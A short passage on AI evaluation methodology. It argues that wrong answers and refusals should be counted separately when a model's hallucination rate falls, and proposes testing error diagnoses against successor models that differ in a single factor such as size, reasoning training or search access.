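Wrong answers and refusals need separate counts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of knowledge and hallucination, mainly because the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. If the score rewarded Astra for declining to guess, a forecast that it would know more facts could seem correct even if it didn't.

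The most informative successor models would differ from the older model in one way, such as size, reasoning training or access to search. If the diagnosis is right, search should mostly fix the failures labelled as knowledge gaps or recall failures, and reasoning training should fix more of those labelled as reasoning failures. Ordinary releases change several things at once, so they are a harder test of whether a diagnosis is useful in practice. If the forecast from overall scores does just as well across many such releases, evaluators who only want to predict the next total score could skip diagnosing errors.
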